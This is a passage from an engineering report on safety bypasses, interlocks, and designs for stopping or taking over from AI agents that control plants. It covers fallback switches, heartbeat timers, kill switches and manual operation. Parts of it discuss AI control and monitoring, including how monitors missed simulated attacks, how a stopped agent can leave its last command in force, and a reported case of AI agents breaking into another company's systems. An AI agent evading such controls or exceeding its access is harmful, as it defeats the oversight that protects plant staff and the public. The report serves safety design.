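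About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped, and it exploded within five minutes. Five workers died and three were severely injured. The operator was among the dead, so investigators reconstructed his actions from the hoses, the valves and the survivors' accounts.

The factory's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had installed the bypass for emergencies. A supervisor had to authorise its use but did not have to be present, and this operator never asked for authorisation. In 1992 a hazard review had recommended requiring a supervisor's key and having a supervisor present, but the owner adopted neither measure. In February 2004 an operator used the bypass without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor by mistake. Staff were given until 1 April to produce a new design. They met several times but could not agree on one, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

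The third case involved a computer password. Sterigenics used ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas, to sterilise medical products in Ontario, California. At the end of each cycle, a pump drew most of the gas out of the chamber, and a computer then flushed the chamber repeatedly with nitrogen or air. After these gas washes, operators opened the door about six inches, which also opened a duct to an emissions-control unit that contained an open flame.

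On 19 August 2004, technicians ran a test cycle with 125 pounds of ethylene oxide and no products in the chamber. They believed the washes served only to remove gas from the products, so they asked the maintenance supervisor for permission to skip them. He agreed and told a technician the password. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) found that the first evacuation removes only 55 to 60 percent of the gas. About 50 pounds remained in the chamber, and no instrument measured it. The concentration was roughly 18 percent, and ethylene oxide can explode in air at 2.6 percent.

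When the technician opened the door, gas reached the flame, and the fire ran back along the duct and blew the chamber apart. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked in the sterilisation area, but nobody was there then. The explosion disrupted the plant's operations for nine months.

Only Three Mile Island is a good example of people misreading a plant under stress. The Sterigenics technicians had time to discuss their plan, and the evening at Illiopolis had been normal until the valve opened. In each accident, someone was confident about the condition of the equipment but wrong. More time might not have helped at Sterigenics. Of the ten employees investigators interviewed there, only the managers and senior engineers understood why an empty chamber needed washing.

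Accident investigations also give a one-sided sample, because investigators examine the bypasses that caused explosions and rarely those that let a technician finish a test. These cases therefore cannot show how often operators are right to overrule a protection. But because a single mistake can be catastrophic, as these cases show, there is good reason to make some protections hard to defeat even if operators are usually right.

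### The German 30-minute rule

Germany's nuclear safety standards commission, the KTA, built this reasoning into its design rules. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985) called for the reactor protection system to start protective actions automatically. Designers could let people start, interrupt or reset those actions only in justified exceptions. They also had to ensure that no accident would require a manual protective action within the first 30 minutes, although the rule allowed exceptions for very rare events. Reviews in 1990, 1995 and 2000 left the text unchanged, and KTA (2015) issued a new edition under the same title.

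The 30-minute requirement set how long the plant had to cope by itself, but it did not lock the operators out, so someone who misread the situation after five minutes could still interfere. A separate clause gave the protection system's signals priority over "operational control signals" when the two conflicted at the same safety equipment. The clause did not mention manual commands, but an operator's routine command from the control desk would normally be an operational control signal. With such an arrangement at Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps would probably have kept running at full flow for as long as the automatic signal lasted.

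The one exception to this priority was that some devices protecting a single machine, such as one that stops a pump before it damages itself, could outrank the reactor protection system. So even a strict hierarchy required someone to decide whether damage to the pump was worse than the loss of its flow.

Automation with this much authority must be hard to mislead. KTA wanted the system to detect each accident from at least two physically different measurements, such as neutron flux and pressure. Designers had to assume that one component would fail at random during the accident. They also had to assume that all devices of one type would fail together, unless they could rule that out, and to consider the effects of a protective action starting when nothing was wrong.

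KTA defined an "unambiguously safety-directed" action as one that cannot prevent any other protective action, even if it starts by mistake. Its example is the rapid shutdown of a reactor. Closing the valves on a leaking cooling loop would not qualify if the plant might need that loop to cool the core. Designers had to avoid such ambiguous actions where they could and justify any that remained. The definition is useful well beyond nuclear power because it identifies the commands that automation and operators can both be allowed to give unconditionally.

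### Limits in the cockpit

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor trip, so its designers cannot resolve a conflict between pilot and computer by shutting the machine down. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers limit what the pilot can command. In normal operation they cap the load on the airframe at 2.5 times gravity and the bank angle at 67 degrees. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to prevent a stall.

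Airbus argues that its flight limits help pilots in emergencies. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back, and the computers deliver the steepest climb that the limits allow. Without the limits, the pilot would have a second or two to judge how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling or overloading the wings. The pilot still chooses the direction, and the computers restrict only how extreme the maneuver can be.

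Boeing made a different choice for the 777. Its controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed those limits. The argument for this design is that bending the airframe is better than hitting the ground, and that no designer can foresee every emergency. Neither company's safety record has settled which design is better.

Airbus's limits are not absolute either. If enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft reverts to simpler control rules that drop some or all of the protections. The computer can therefore overrule the pilot only while its data appears to be good. It is hard to guarantee that the data is good. Flight computers acted on false angle-of-attack readings on Qantas Flight 72, as did a different automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX.

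### How to govern a bypass

Even a plant whose automatic protections can overrule the operators sometimes has to switch those protections off for testing and repair. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. It also requires controls on who can apply a bypass, a limit on how long it lasts and a record of its status.

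The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, gives similar advice. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's summary, a plant should have a formal bypass policy, check that the method of bypassing is suitable, monitor the process throughout, set a time limit and inform everyone affected. The table compares these requirements with the weaknesses that investigators found in 2004.

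| Requirement | Good practice | Weakness in the 2004 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A manager who understands the hazard signs a written permit | At Illiopolis spoken approval was enough, and the operator did not seek it |
| Key or password | Nobody can apply the bypass without one | Anyone at Illiopolis could connect the emergency hose |
| Time limit | The permit expires, and continuing needs a new decision | The Illiopolis hose procedure omitted recognised controls on bypasses |
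| Visible indication | A lamp or alarm shows that the protection is off | A switch at Illiopolis disabled gas detection, and only its position showed this |
| Substitute measures | Something else covers the same hazard | Nothing at Sterigenics measured the gas after the technicians skipped the washes |
| Log | Staff record who applied the bypass, when and why | Use of the Illiopolis hose left no trace |
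| Restoration | A second person confirms that the protection is back in service | Wooden blocks that disabled the Illiopolis water sprays could stay in place after maintenance |

After the explosion, Formosa's three other American PVC plants began requiring a manager to sign a permit for each bypass. The permit had to name alternative safeguards, and staff had to re-evaluate the bypass every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that such a policy, together with physical control of the emergency hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths.

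Requiring a second person's key or password does not always prevent a mistake, though the safeguard may look sound on paper. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, every reactor's bottom valve had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and another for the control room. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Everyone had followed the procedure until the cleaning operator chose the reactor. At Sterigenics, the password requirement made technicians ask a supervisor, but he shared their misunderstanding.

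A key restricts who can act, but it takes something like a measurement to correct that person's mistaken belief. A pressure gauge beside D310's valve or a gas sensor in the sterilisation chamber would have revealed the mistake, so a good permit requires a reading as well as a signature. A person should sign even when an AI agent has requested the bypass.

The design and control of a bypass also affect how much a safeguard can be counted on to reduce risk. Many plants use layer of protection analysis, which credits each independent safeguard with a reduction in risk. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reasoned that the Illiopolis interlock would probably receive no credit in such an analysis, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable.

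### A four-hour test

Suppose a technician needs to test the heated tank's pressure transmitter with false high pressures between 9:00 and 13:00 while the tank stays in use. The shift manager signs a permit for this one transmitter and these four hours. As a substitute measure, the permit requires an operator to stand beside the tank with a separate pressure gauge and the hardwired stop button, do no other work, and press the button if the gauge reaches the trip pressure.

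The manager turns a key switch, a lamp lights in the control room and the log records the time. In the earlier circuit equation, S = B × T, T is the output of the safety-instrumented system. The bypass holds T at 1 whatever the transmitter reads, so S = B and the button is now the only protection in this circuit against overpressure.

Now suppose that the pressure would reach the trip point about once in ten years. The chance that it does so during a given four-hour period is

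0.1 × 4 ÷ 8,760 = 0.000046, or about 1 in 22,000.

The failure rates from the earlier stop-circuit example, including one time in ten for the operator and button, give these risks.

| Situation | Chance that the pressure reaches the trip point and the steam stays on |
|---|---|
| Four hours with the trip in service and no operator at the button | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| Four hours with the trip bypassed and an operator at the gauge | About 1 in 210,000 |
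| Four hours with the trip bypassed and nobody watching | About 1 in 22,000 |
| A year with the trip bypassed and nobody watching | About 1 in 10 |

The operator at the gauge removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. But forgotten bypasses, in the last row, matter most. If one test in 1,000 ends with the bypass still on and nobody notices for a year, forgotten bypasses add an average risk of 1 in 10,000 to each test, about 20 times the risk of the four hours themselves with an operator on watch.

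Restoring the trip therefore deserves as much care as permitting the bypass. When the technician finishes, he reconnects the transmitter to the tank and compares its reading with the separate gauge. The manager turns the key back, and a second person checks that the lamp is out and that the safety logic is reading the live pressure. The operator stays at the button until these checks are complete. If the work overruns, an alarm sounds at 13:00 and the manager must either issue a new permit or shut off the steam. The switch could instead restore the trip automatically at 13:00. This might cause an unwanted shutdown if the technician were still applying high pressure to the transmitter, but it would make a forgotten bypass far less likely.

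A better-equipped tank has three transmitters and trips when any two of them read high. The technician can then take one out of service without losing the automatic trip, but its reliability depends heavily on how the logic treats the missing reading. If the missing reading counts as normal, both remaining transmitters must work. If each fails one time in 200, the pair fails about one time in 100. If the missing reading counts as high, only one of the other two has to work, and both fail together one time in 40,000, ignoring common causes. However, a single false high reading will then shut off the steam.

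KTA put a similar limit on maintenance in reactors. If the equipment still in service could not do its job after one more random failure, the operators had to bring the plant to a safe state without delay, either by shutting down or, if quicker, by finishing the repair.

### Does this conflict with an unblockable stop?

On the heated tank, B and T are multiplied, so either the operator or the automatic protection can shut off the steam, and neither can keep it on against the other. The protection cannot block the operator's command to stop, but it can refuse a command to continue.

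Reactor trips work the same way. In the boiling-water reactors that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes, automatic and manual shutdowns both insert the control rods fully within seconds. Neither depends on whether the other was correct. The American requirement that a protective action go to completion is also consistent with both views.

Sterigenics made the same distinction between stopping and bypassing. Operators could abort a sterilisation cycle at once with a button in the control room, but they needed a manager's password to change the sequence in any other way. At about 1:30 a.m. on the day of the explosion, the computer warned of a gas injection fault in one chamber, and the operators pressed the abort button. The system pumped out the gas, washed the chamber and left it safe to open. That afternoon, technicians used the password to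 change the sequence in the same chamber, and the chamber exploded.

The abort was safe because it included the washes. A button that only cut the power would have left the gas in the chamber, so a stop command that operators can use without permission has to bring the system to the safe state.

Cases are harder when people disagree about which action is safe, because a control labeled "stop" can act as a bypass, depending on the hazard. At Three Mile Island, the operators took the seemingly cautious step of turning down a pump because they were worried about overfilling the cooling circuit. Less water was safer for that hazard, but the core was actually losing coolant, so reducing the flow had the effect of a bypass.

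The Illiopolis interlock had the same problem. Making PVC releases heat, and if cooling fails the reaction can run out of control. Operators were then supposed to open the reactor's bottom valve and connect it to an empty reactor, which would spread the load and help mix in a chemical that slows the reaction. But the pressure during such an emergency was well above 10 psi, so the interlock kept the valve shut. Borden added the air hose for this reason. An interlock that nobody could override would have prevented both the April 2004 release and the emergency transfer.

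An absolute interlock would still have left the reactors protected from overpressure, because each had a relief system that would vent vinyl chloride outdoors before the pressure became too high. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Borden designed the transfer to avoid such a release, which it would have had to report to the environmental regulator. Venting a flammable carcinogen is serious, but it's hard to argue that preventing it justified an unlocked hose that could empty a reactor onto the factory floor.

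A more precise interlock might have met both needs. D310's contents reached the floor because its bottom valve and drain valve were both open. Designers could have let the bottom valve open under pressure only while the drain valve was locked shut, which would have kept the route to another reactor available. In February 2004, the batch went into a processing tank by mistake, and vinyl chloride escaped through the tank's vent. To prevent that, the interlock would also have needed to check that the receiving vessel was an empty reactor.

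## The case for stopping the AI and falling back on ordinary automation

Many faults in an AI agent do not require shutting down the plant. The agent may lose its network connection, misread a sensor or pick a target that wastes steam. The valves, pumps and local controllers still work, and in most plants ordinary automation ran them before the agent was installed. Supporters of the third approach would cut off the agent, return control to that automation and keep the plant running.

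### Why a cheaper stop comes sooner

An operator who suspects an AI agent of a mistake is rarely sure of it. Suppose that shutting down the heated tank loses a batch worth $20,000, and that a real fault, if nobody acts, causes $200,000 of damage. If p is the chance that the fault is real, shutting down pays when

p × 200,000 > 20,000,

or when p is above 10 percent. Switching to ordinary automation costs perhaps $200 in extra steam, so it pays as soon as p passes 0.1 percent. If the operator's suspicion starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five minutes, the cheaper action makes sense about 33 minutes before the shutdown does.

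Operators don't do this calculation at the panel, but they hesitate because they know what a lost batch costs. The calculation also assumes that removing the agent fixes the fault. If it fixed only half of such faults, the threshold would rise to 0.2 percent, which is still low. Removing the agent doesn't help if the cause is a jammed valve or a sensor that the ordinary controller also uses.

The difference in consequences is greater in a data centre. Wild (2026) points out in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that cooling can stop almost instantly in a power failure while the computers go on producing heat. According to *Data Center Controls Reliability*, an article in the journal of the engineering society ASHRAE, the loss of one controller should not stop a data centre's cooling. Engineers had this rule before AI arrived. To meet it, designers can duplicate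 the central controller or give each unit local controls that fail safe, and many do both. On this view, an AI agent is another controller, so losing it should not stop the cooling either.

Some policy analysts take a similar position on AI in general. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral disruption. It suggests several questions to ask before issuing an order, including which mechanism would halt the incident with the least disruption.

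### How control passes back

The tank's design first removes the agent's direct control of the steam valve. The agent writes a target temperature to one memory location in the local controller, and the controller's PID loop sets how far the valve opens. The agent has no permission to write anywhere else, so it cannot change its own limits.

The controller checks each target before using it. Suppose the engineers allow 60 to 85 °C and a change of at most 1 °C per write, and the agent writes every five minutes. The target is 78 °C when a fault makes the agent request 140 °C. The controller raises the target only to 79 °C. If the agent keeps requesting 140 °C, the target reaches 85 °C half an hour after the first bad request and stays there. The tank is then hotter than intended but still within the range the engineers judged safe, and the operator has had half an hour to notice the rise.

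Limits don't protect against an agent that stops communicating, because its last target stays in the controller's memory. The agent therefore also sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a timer in the local controller. The timer works like the watchdog timer described earlier, except that when the signals stop, the controller drops the agent's target and the plant keeps running. The heartbeat should be a number that changes every time, since a frozen program can leave the same "1" in memory indefinitely.

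A longer timer reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real failure. If the agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the network loses one message in 100 at random, a controller that reacted to a single missing heartbeat would take the tank out of AI control about 86 times a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce that to about once in four months, but add 20 seconds of delay. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so three misses in a row would happen more often than this estimate.

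The operator also has a switch on the panel. Let K be 1 while the switch permits AI control, H be 1 while heartbeats arrive on time, and V be 1 while the tank's measurements stay within tolerance. The controller uses the agent's target only while

A = K × H × V

equals 1. When A falls to 0, the controller loads a preset target, say 75 °C, and latches, so that the agent cannot resume control simply by reconnecting. All of this runs in the controller's program. If the controller itself freezes, the switch does nothing and the operator needs the hardwired stop.

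The handover can also cause problems. If the target suddenly drops by 10 degrees, a PID loop with a gain of 4 percent per degree closes the valve by 40 percentage points at once. The controller can avoid this by lowering the target gradually, for example from 85 to 75 °C over 20 minutes.

An agent that sets the valve opening directly, as the one at the ENEOS chemical plant does, needs a different method. A standby PID loop has to take over in mid-process. Leaving out the rate term, its output is

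u = K_p × e + I,

where K_p is the gain, e is the error and I is the part that has accumulated over time. Suppose the agent leaves the valve 62 percent open with the tank 3 °C below target. With a gain of 4, the first term is 12, so the controller must set I to 50 for its first output to match the valve's present position. If I still held an old value of 20, the valve would jump to 32 percent. Engineers call a handover without such a jump bumpless transfer.

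A smooth handover starts from the agent's last command, which is a problem if that command is the danger. It seems sensible to ramp from the last target to the preset after a lost connection, when that target was probably fine, and to go straight to the preset when the tank is too hot or the operator has turned the switch.

### Google's cooling system and its successor

Google's data centre cooling system, described earlier, had most of these parts by 2018. Besides the local limit checks and the operators' way back to ordinary rules, Gamble and Gao report that the AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically made a smooth transfer to a neutral state. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller energy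 savings as a result. Gamble and Gao mention constant communication between the cloud and the site but give no timeout, so an outsider cannot tell how long the cooling would have followed an old command if contact was lost.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, related controller that Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tried on two chiller plants. One served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the AI chose up to 12 settings, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52 °F and the number of pumps to run. The building management system checked each choice and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

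By default, the site's ordinary rules ran everything. The AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff at either company could also disable the AI if a recommendation made them uncomfortable. After someone disconnected the AI manually, Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

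The trial used this fallback unusually often because the experimenters alternated daily between the AI and the rules to compare their energy use. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, so a day on the rules gives up roughly those savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the trial as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, but newer systems suggest that falling back would give up similar savings. At Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre, a learned controller saves 11 to 15 percent of cooling costs over the baseline controls, according to the data centre research body Uptime Institute.

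Luo and colleagues also found fixed limits hard to specify. They ended up with 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Building managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, which was harmless because control returned to the rule-based automation. A missing constraint is worse, because the AI can then choose settings that are each within their own limits but bad in combination.

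The fallback can also uncover faults that the AI has been compensating for. At one site, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water. Ordinary rules would have set it to 45 °F and produced 43 °F water, which only wastes energy. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2 °F too low instead, the same rules would have produced water 2 °F too warm, and staff would have discovered this just after switching off the AI for some other reason. Regular days under ordinary control, like those in the trial, would reveal such errors at a better time.

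### What the security agencies advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it jointly on 3 December 2025. They include the agencies responsible for cyber security in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

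On fallback, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners mainly ask operators to make sure that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation, which is close to the design above. They also ask operators to set thresholds for leaving AI control, such as when the AI's performance or safety drops below a required level. Staff should add the new ways the AI can fail to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. Purchasers should specify when AI features can be switched off, and the operator should hold that control.

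The agencies are warier of letting AI control equipment directly, and advise limiting this when no human is in the loop. They cite safety, the risk that AI may respond too slowly for the process, and the fact that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing control logic, they suggest building in points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the plant's state.

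Human approval of every action is hard to apply to a controller that acts every five minutes. An operator would face 288 decisions a day and would probably accept most of them without much review. Fixed limits, with human approval for anything outside them, would keep people involved in the decisions that matter, and the agencies seem to intend this with their intervention points.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false data that operators then act on. Under this advice, a language model could still propose a target temperature, but it should not decide whether the tank is too hot or whether the plant should leave AI control. The comparisons that set H and V therefore belong in simple fixed code.

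The agencies give no figures for thresholds or timeouts, which is reasonable for advice that covers both dams and factories but leaves the hardest engineering to each site. Suppliers have begun to offer products that could help. In Control Global's *Avoid irrecoverable failure with industrial orchestration* (2026), Caleb Eastman of Siemens argues for a layer of fixed rules between AI models and plant control that can override the AI and always lets people do so too. Siemens sells industrial software, so Eastman is not a neutral source. Such a layer can keep track of the whole plant, which a single local controller cannot, but it is also another large program that can fail, so a plant that buys one should still keep the limits in its local controllers.

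### European law

The stop provision in Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits this approach closely. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The AI system must halt, but the Article does not say that the plant must halt with it. A switch that replaces an agent's targets with preset ones would seem to satisfy the wording. A switch that only froze the agent's last target would be harder to defend, because that target might be unsafe.

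The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's introductory recitals is fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that only saves energy in a data hall may fall outside the category, although the Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property.

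Article 14 was originally due to apply to these infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the same agreement, AI in machinery falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Under it, a fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself and it works with some autonomy, the control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

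Most machines must also have an emergency stop that works at all times, whatever the operating mode, and that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. On all other machines, a manufacturer cannot substitute a return to ordinary automation for the emergency stop. A laboratory robot arm directed by an AI agent will therefore normally need two controls, one to remove the agent and one to stop the arm.

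### Stops for software agents

Companies that run AI agents in offices and data systems have acquired products for stopping them in 2026, and some of those agents may soon have access to buildings and plants. These products work at the points where agents depend on other software. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes them as a control layer outside the model's reasoning, so the agent cannot switch off its own stop.

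One method is to revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it use other systems. At the identity-management company Okta, an administrator does this by hand, disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot get new access tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too.

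Another method blocks the agent's access to its AI model. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, explains how its product Agent Kill Switch does this. Detection rules flag suspicious behaviour, and a person reviews the flag. If that person quarantines the agent, a gateway refuses its requests to the model. The person can reverse the quarantine in seconds. MuleSoft advertises that staff can halt one agent and leave everything else running, which is this section's argument applied to office software. The block works only at gateways where an administrator has installed it, and only if the detection and blocking rules identify the agent in the same way.

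The developer of a model can also halt a session. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a manual for customers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Depending on how a customer connects to the model, the monitor may be able to send an alert but not stop anything automatically, and it does not cover one older type of connection at all. The review runs while the agent works, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor reacts.

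OpenAI has adopted a deadline for pausing its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI introduced the rule after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. The rule covers training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools, and all tool use by the company's Astra models. Its best feature is that doubt is enough to trigger a pause, so nobody has to prove that something is wrong. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

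All of these stops depend on someone or something noticing the problem. Axios also reports a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which automated monitors faced 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. Anthropic published those results with an earlier model, and monitors may have improved since. A temperature limit in a local controller works whether or not anyone has recognised an attack.

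### The last command

When an agent controls equipment, the strongest criticism of these products is that they act on the agent but leave its last physical command in force. OpenAI tells customers that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions, and that even a record marked as paused does not confirm that execution stopped.

Suppose the agent at the heated tank sets the valve opening directly and has just opened it wide, so the tank warms by 2 °C a minute. An administrator in another city then disables the agent. The local controller has no heartbeat timer, so it keeps the valve open when new commands stop arriving. The administrator's screen shows a successful stop while the tank continues to warm. The table compares this with other arrangements. It leaves out the automatic pressure trip, which should act before the tank reaches the larger temperature increases listed.

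| Arrangement | How long the valve stays open | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes silent and a heartbeat timer returns control after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 °C |
| An operator reaches the panel switch in 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 °C |
| An administrator blocks new tokens, but the agent's present token has 15 minutes left | Possibly 15 minutes, plus the heartbeat delay | 31 °C |
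| Staff take 30 minutes to judge an alert before pausing the agent | 30 minutes, plus the heartbeat delay | 61 °C |
| Someone disables the agent and there is no heartbeat timer | Until a person or the trip intervenes | No fixed limit |

Supporters of fallback control reply that the objection applies only to a stop with no fallback. If the local controller restores its preset target when the agent's signals stop, then any action that silences the agent, wherever it is taken, will return the tank to ordinary automation within 30 seconds. If the agent could set the target only within limits, its last command can do little harm in that time.

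This reply is persuasive only if the heartbeat stops when the agent does. An agent consists of a model and a program around it that sends the model's choices to the equipment. Blocking access to the model can leave that program running, and it may go on sending heartbeats without any new decisions. Each heartbeat should therefore carry the time of the latest decision, and the controller should reject the heartbeat if that time is too old. An agent with a valid token can also keep sending heartbeats and commands. The operator should turn the local switch first, then check on a separate gauge that the temperature is responding, and deal with the credentials last.

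Restoring the preset targets does not always undo what the AI has done to the plant. Luo and colleagues limited chillers to switching on or off no more than once every two hours, to protect the machines. If an AI turned off a chiller just before staff switched to the ordinary controller, a rule like this could leave that controller one chiller short on a hot afternoon. Engineers need to decide how the fallback will handle everything the AI can change, including anything a preset target cannot reverse. Luo and colleagues excluded two hours of data after every handover so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results, which gives some idea of how long an earlier decision can affect the plant.

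A plant with a fallback switch still needs its hardwired stop. Having both creates a small risk that an operator will try the milder fallback switch first and wait too long to see whether it works. A written rule can reduce that risk. At the tank, the rule might require the operator to press the stop button if the gauge has not turned within two minutes of using the switch.

The approach also requires ordinary automation that can do the job, which some plants lack. At the ENEOS plant, operators ran the distillation column by hand before the AI because PID control could not run it. If the AI fails there, keeping the column at the same efficiency would again require people who know how to run it by hand.

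## The case for being able to run the facility by hand

Engineers who support a fourth approach want staff to be able to run the equipment by hand for hours or days without the software that failed. A hardwired stop leaves the equipment idle, and a fallback switch puts another computer in charge of it. These engineers think stopping the equipment is not enough, because a hospital still needs electricity after someone trips the substation that feeds it, a town still needs water, and a data centre's customers still need their servers. They also argue that staff will hesitate to halt the automation if they cannot do its work themselves.

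### A hand switch on a pump

The most common device for running equipment by hand is the hand-off-auto switch, which has three positions and sits on a panel near a pump or fan. Engineers routinely provide it so that staff can run a machine, or turn it off, during commissioning and maintenance (Brake, 2014, *Automation 101*). Many sites therefore already have the equipment for a manual takeover, though they bought it for another purpose.

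The electrical manufacturer PDL describes the usual wiring of a three-position switch. In the auto position, one contact is in series with the automatic signal, so the motor runs only when the signal calls for it. In the hand position, a second contact bypasses the automatic signal through a parallel path. In the centre position, both contacts are open and the motor stops.

Let C be the controller's command to run, and let "hand" and "auto" each be 1 when the switch is in that position and 0 otherwise. Let L be 1 unless someone has pressed the pump's stop button, and O be 1 unless the motor has tripped on overload. With + meaning "or", the motor has power when

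P = L × O × (hand + auto × C)

equals 1. In hand, this reduces to P = L × O, so nothing the controller does can start or stop the pump. The stop button and the overload trip still work because they are in series with both paths.

DeKalb County's *SCADA Guidelines and Standards* (2021), which covers water and sewage works in the US state of Georgia, requires both the program and the wiring to disable the controller's outputs when an operator selects hand control. The wiring does this even if the program has gone wrong.

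| Protection | In auto | In hand |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout stop button beside the pump | Active | Active |
| Hardwired trips for motor overload and overheating | Active | Active |
| Interlocks in the controller's program | Active | Inactive |

People can miss the risk in the last row. If only the program stops the pump when its well runs low, an operator who selects hand also removes that protection, and the pump may run dry and destroy itself. In this report's terms, the takeover is then also a bypass. A float switch wired in series with L and O would keep the protection in both positions. Designers should decide before an emergency whether each interlock will still work in hand, since the operator at the panel cannot see which ones exist only in the program.

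Two other features of the county's standard need care where an AI agent is involved. In its "remote manual" mode, the operator runs the pump from a screen, but the commands still pass through the controller. The standard also requires a remote reset that can clear any hardwired interlock. This saves a drive to a distant pump station, but an agent with access to the reset could keep clearing the trip on an overheated motor.

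The operator also needs to know what the pump is doing. Lampe and Gold (2025) note in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* that pressure transmitters once only sent out an electrical current, whereas software can change the ranges and calibration of some modern ones. The transmitter's local display can then be as wrong as the control room screen. A mechanical gauge or a glass tube that shows the liquid level avoids this problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

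### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American power industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, describes how the attackers used the companies' own control software and locked operators out of their workstations. They also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, even from a clean computer.

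At one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were offline for three hours from about 3:35 p.m. The study by E-ISAC and SANS also gives a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which they thought was too low. Staff restored the supply by switching equipment by hand. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre accredited by NATO, reports that this required operators on site as well as a change to manual mode in the dispatch centre. Thirty substations in three hours is one every six minutes, so several crews were presumably working at once. Without those crews, restoring the supply would have taken much longer, even with manual switches in place.

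The three Ukrainian power companies restored supply long before their computer systems recovered. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on an American government team's interviews with company staff, reported that all three were still operating under constraints about two months after the attack. A plan for running a facility by hand therefore has to cover weeks, even if the blackout lasts only a few hours.

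CISA advises companies to prepare for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is harder to handle than a power cut or a dead screen, because staff have to distrust readings that look normal and disconnect the automatic commands before they start, or the computer may undo their work.

The Ukrainian case is good evidence that manual switching can restore a distribution network. But a breaker is easy to operate by hand because it is either open or closed and stays where a person puts it.

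### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

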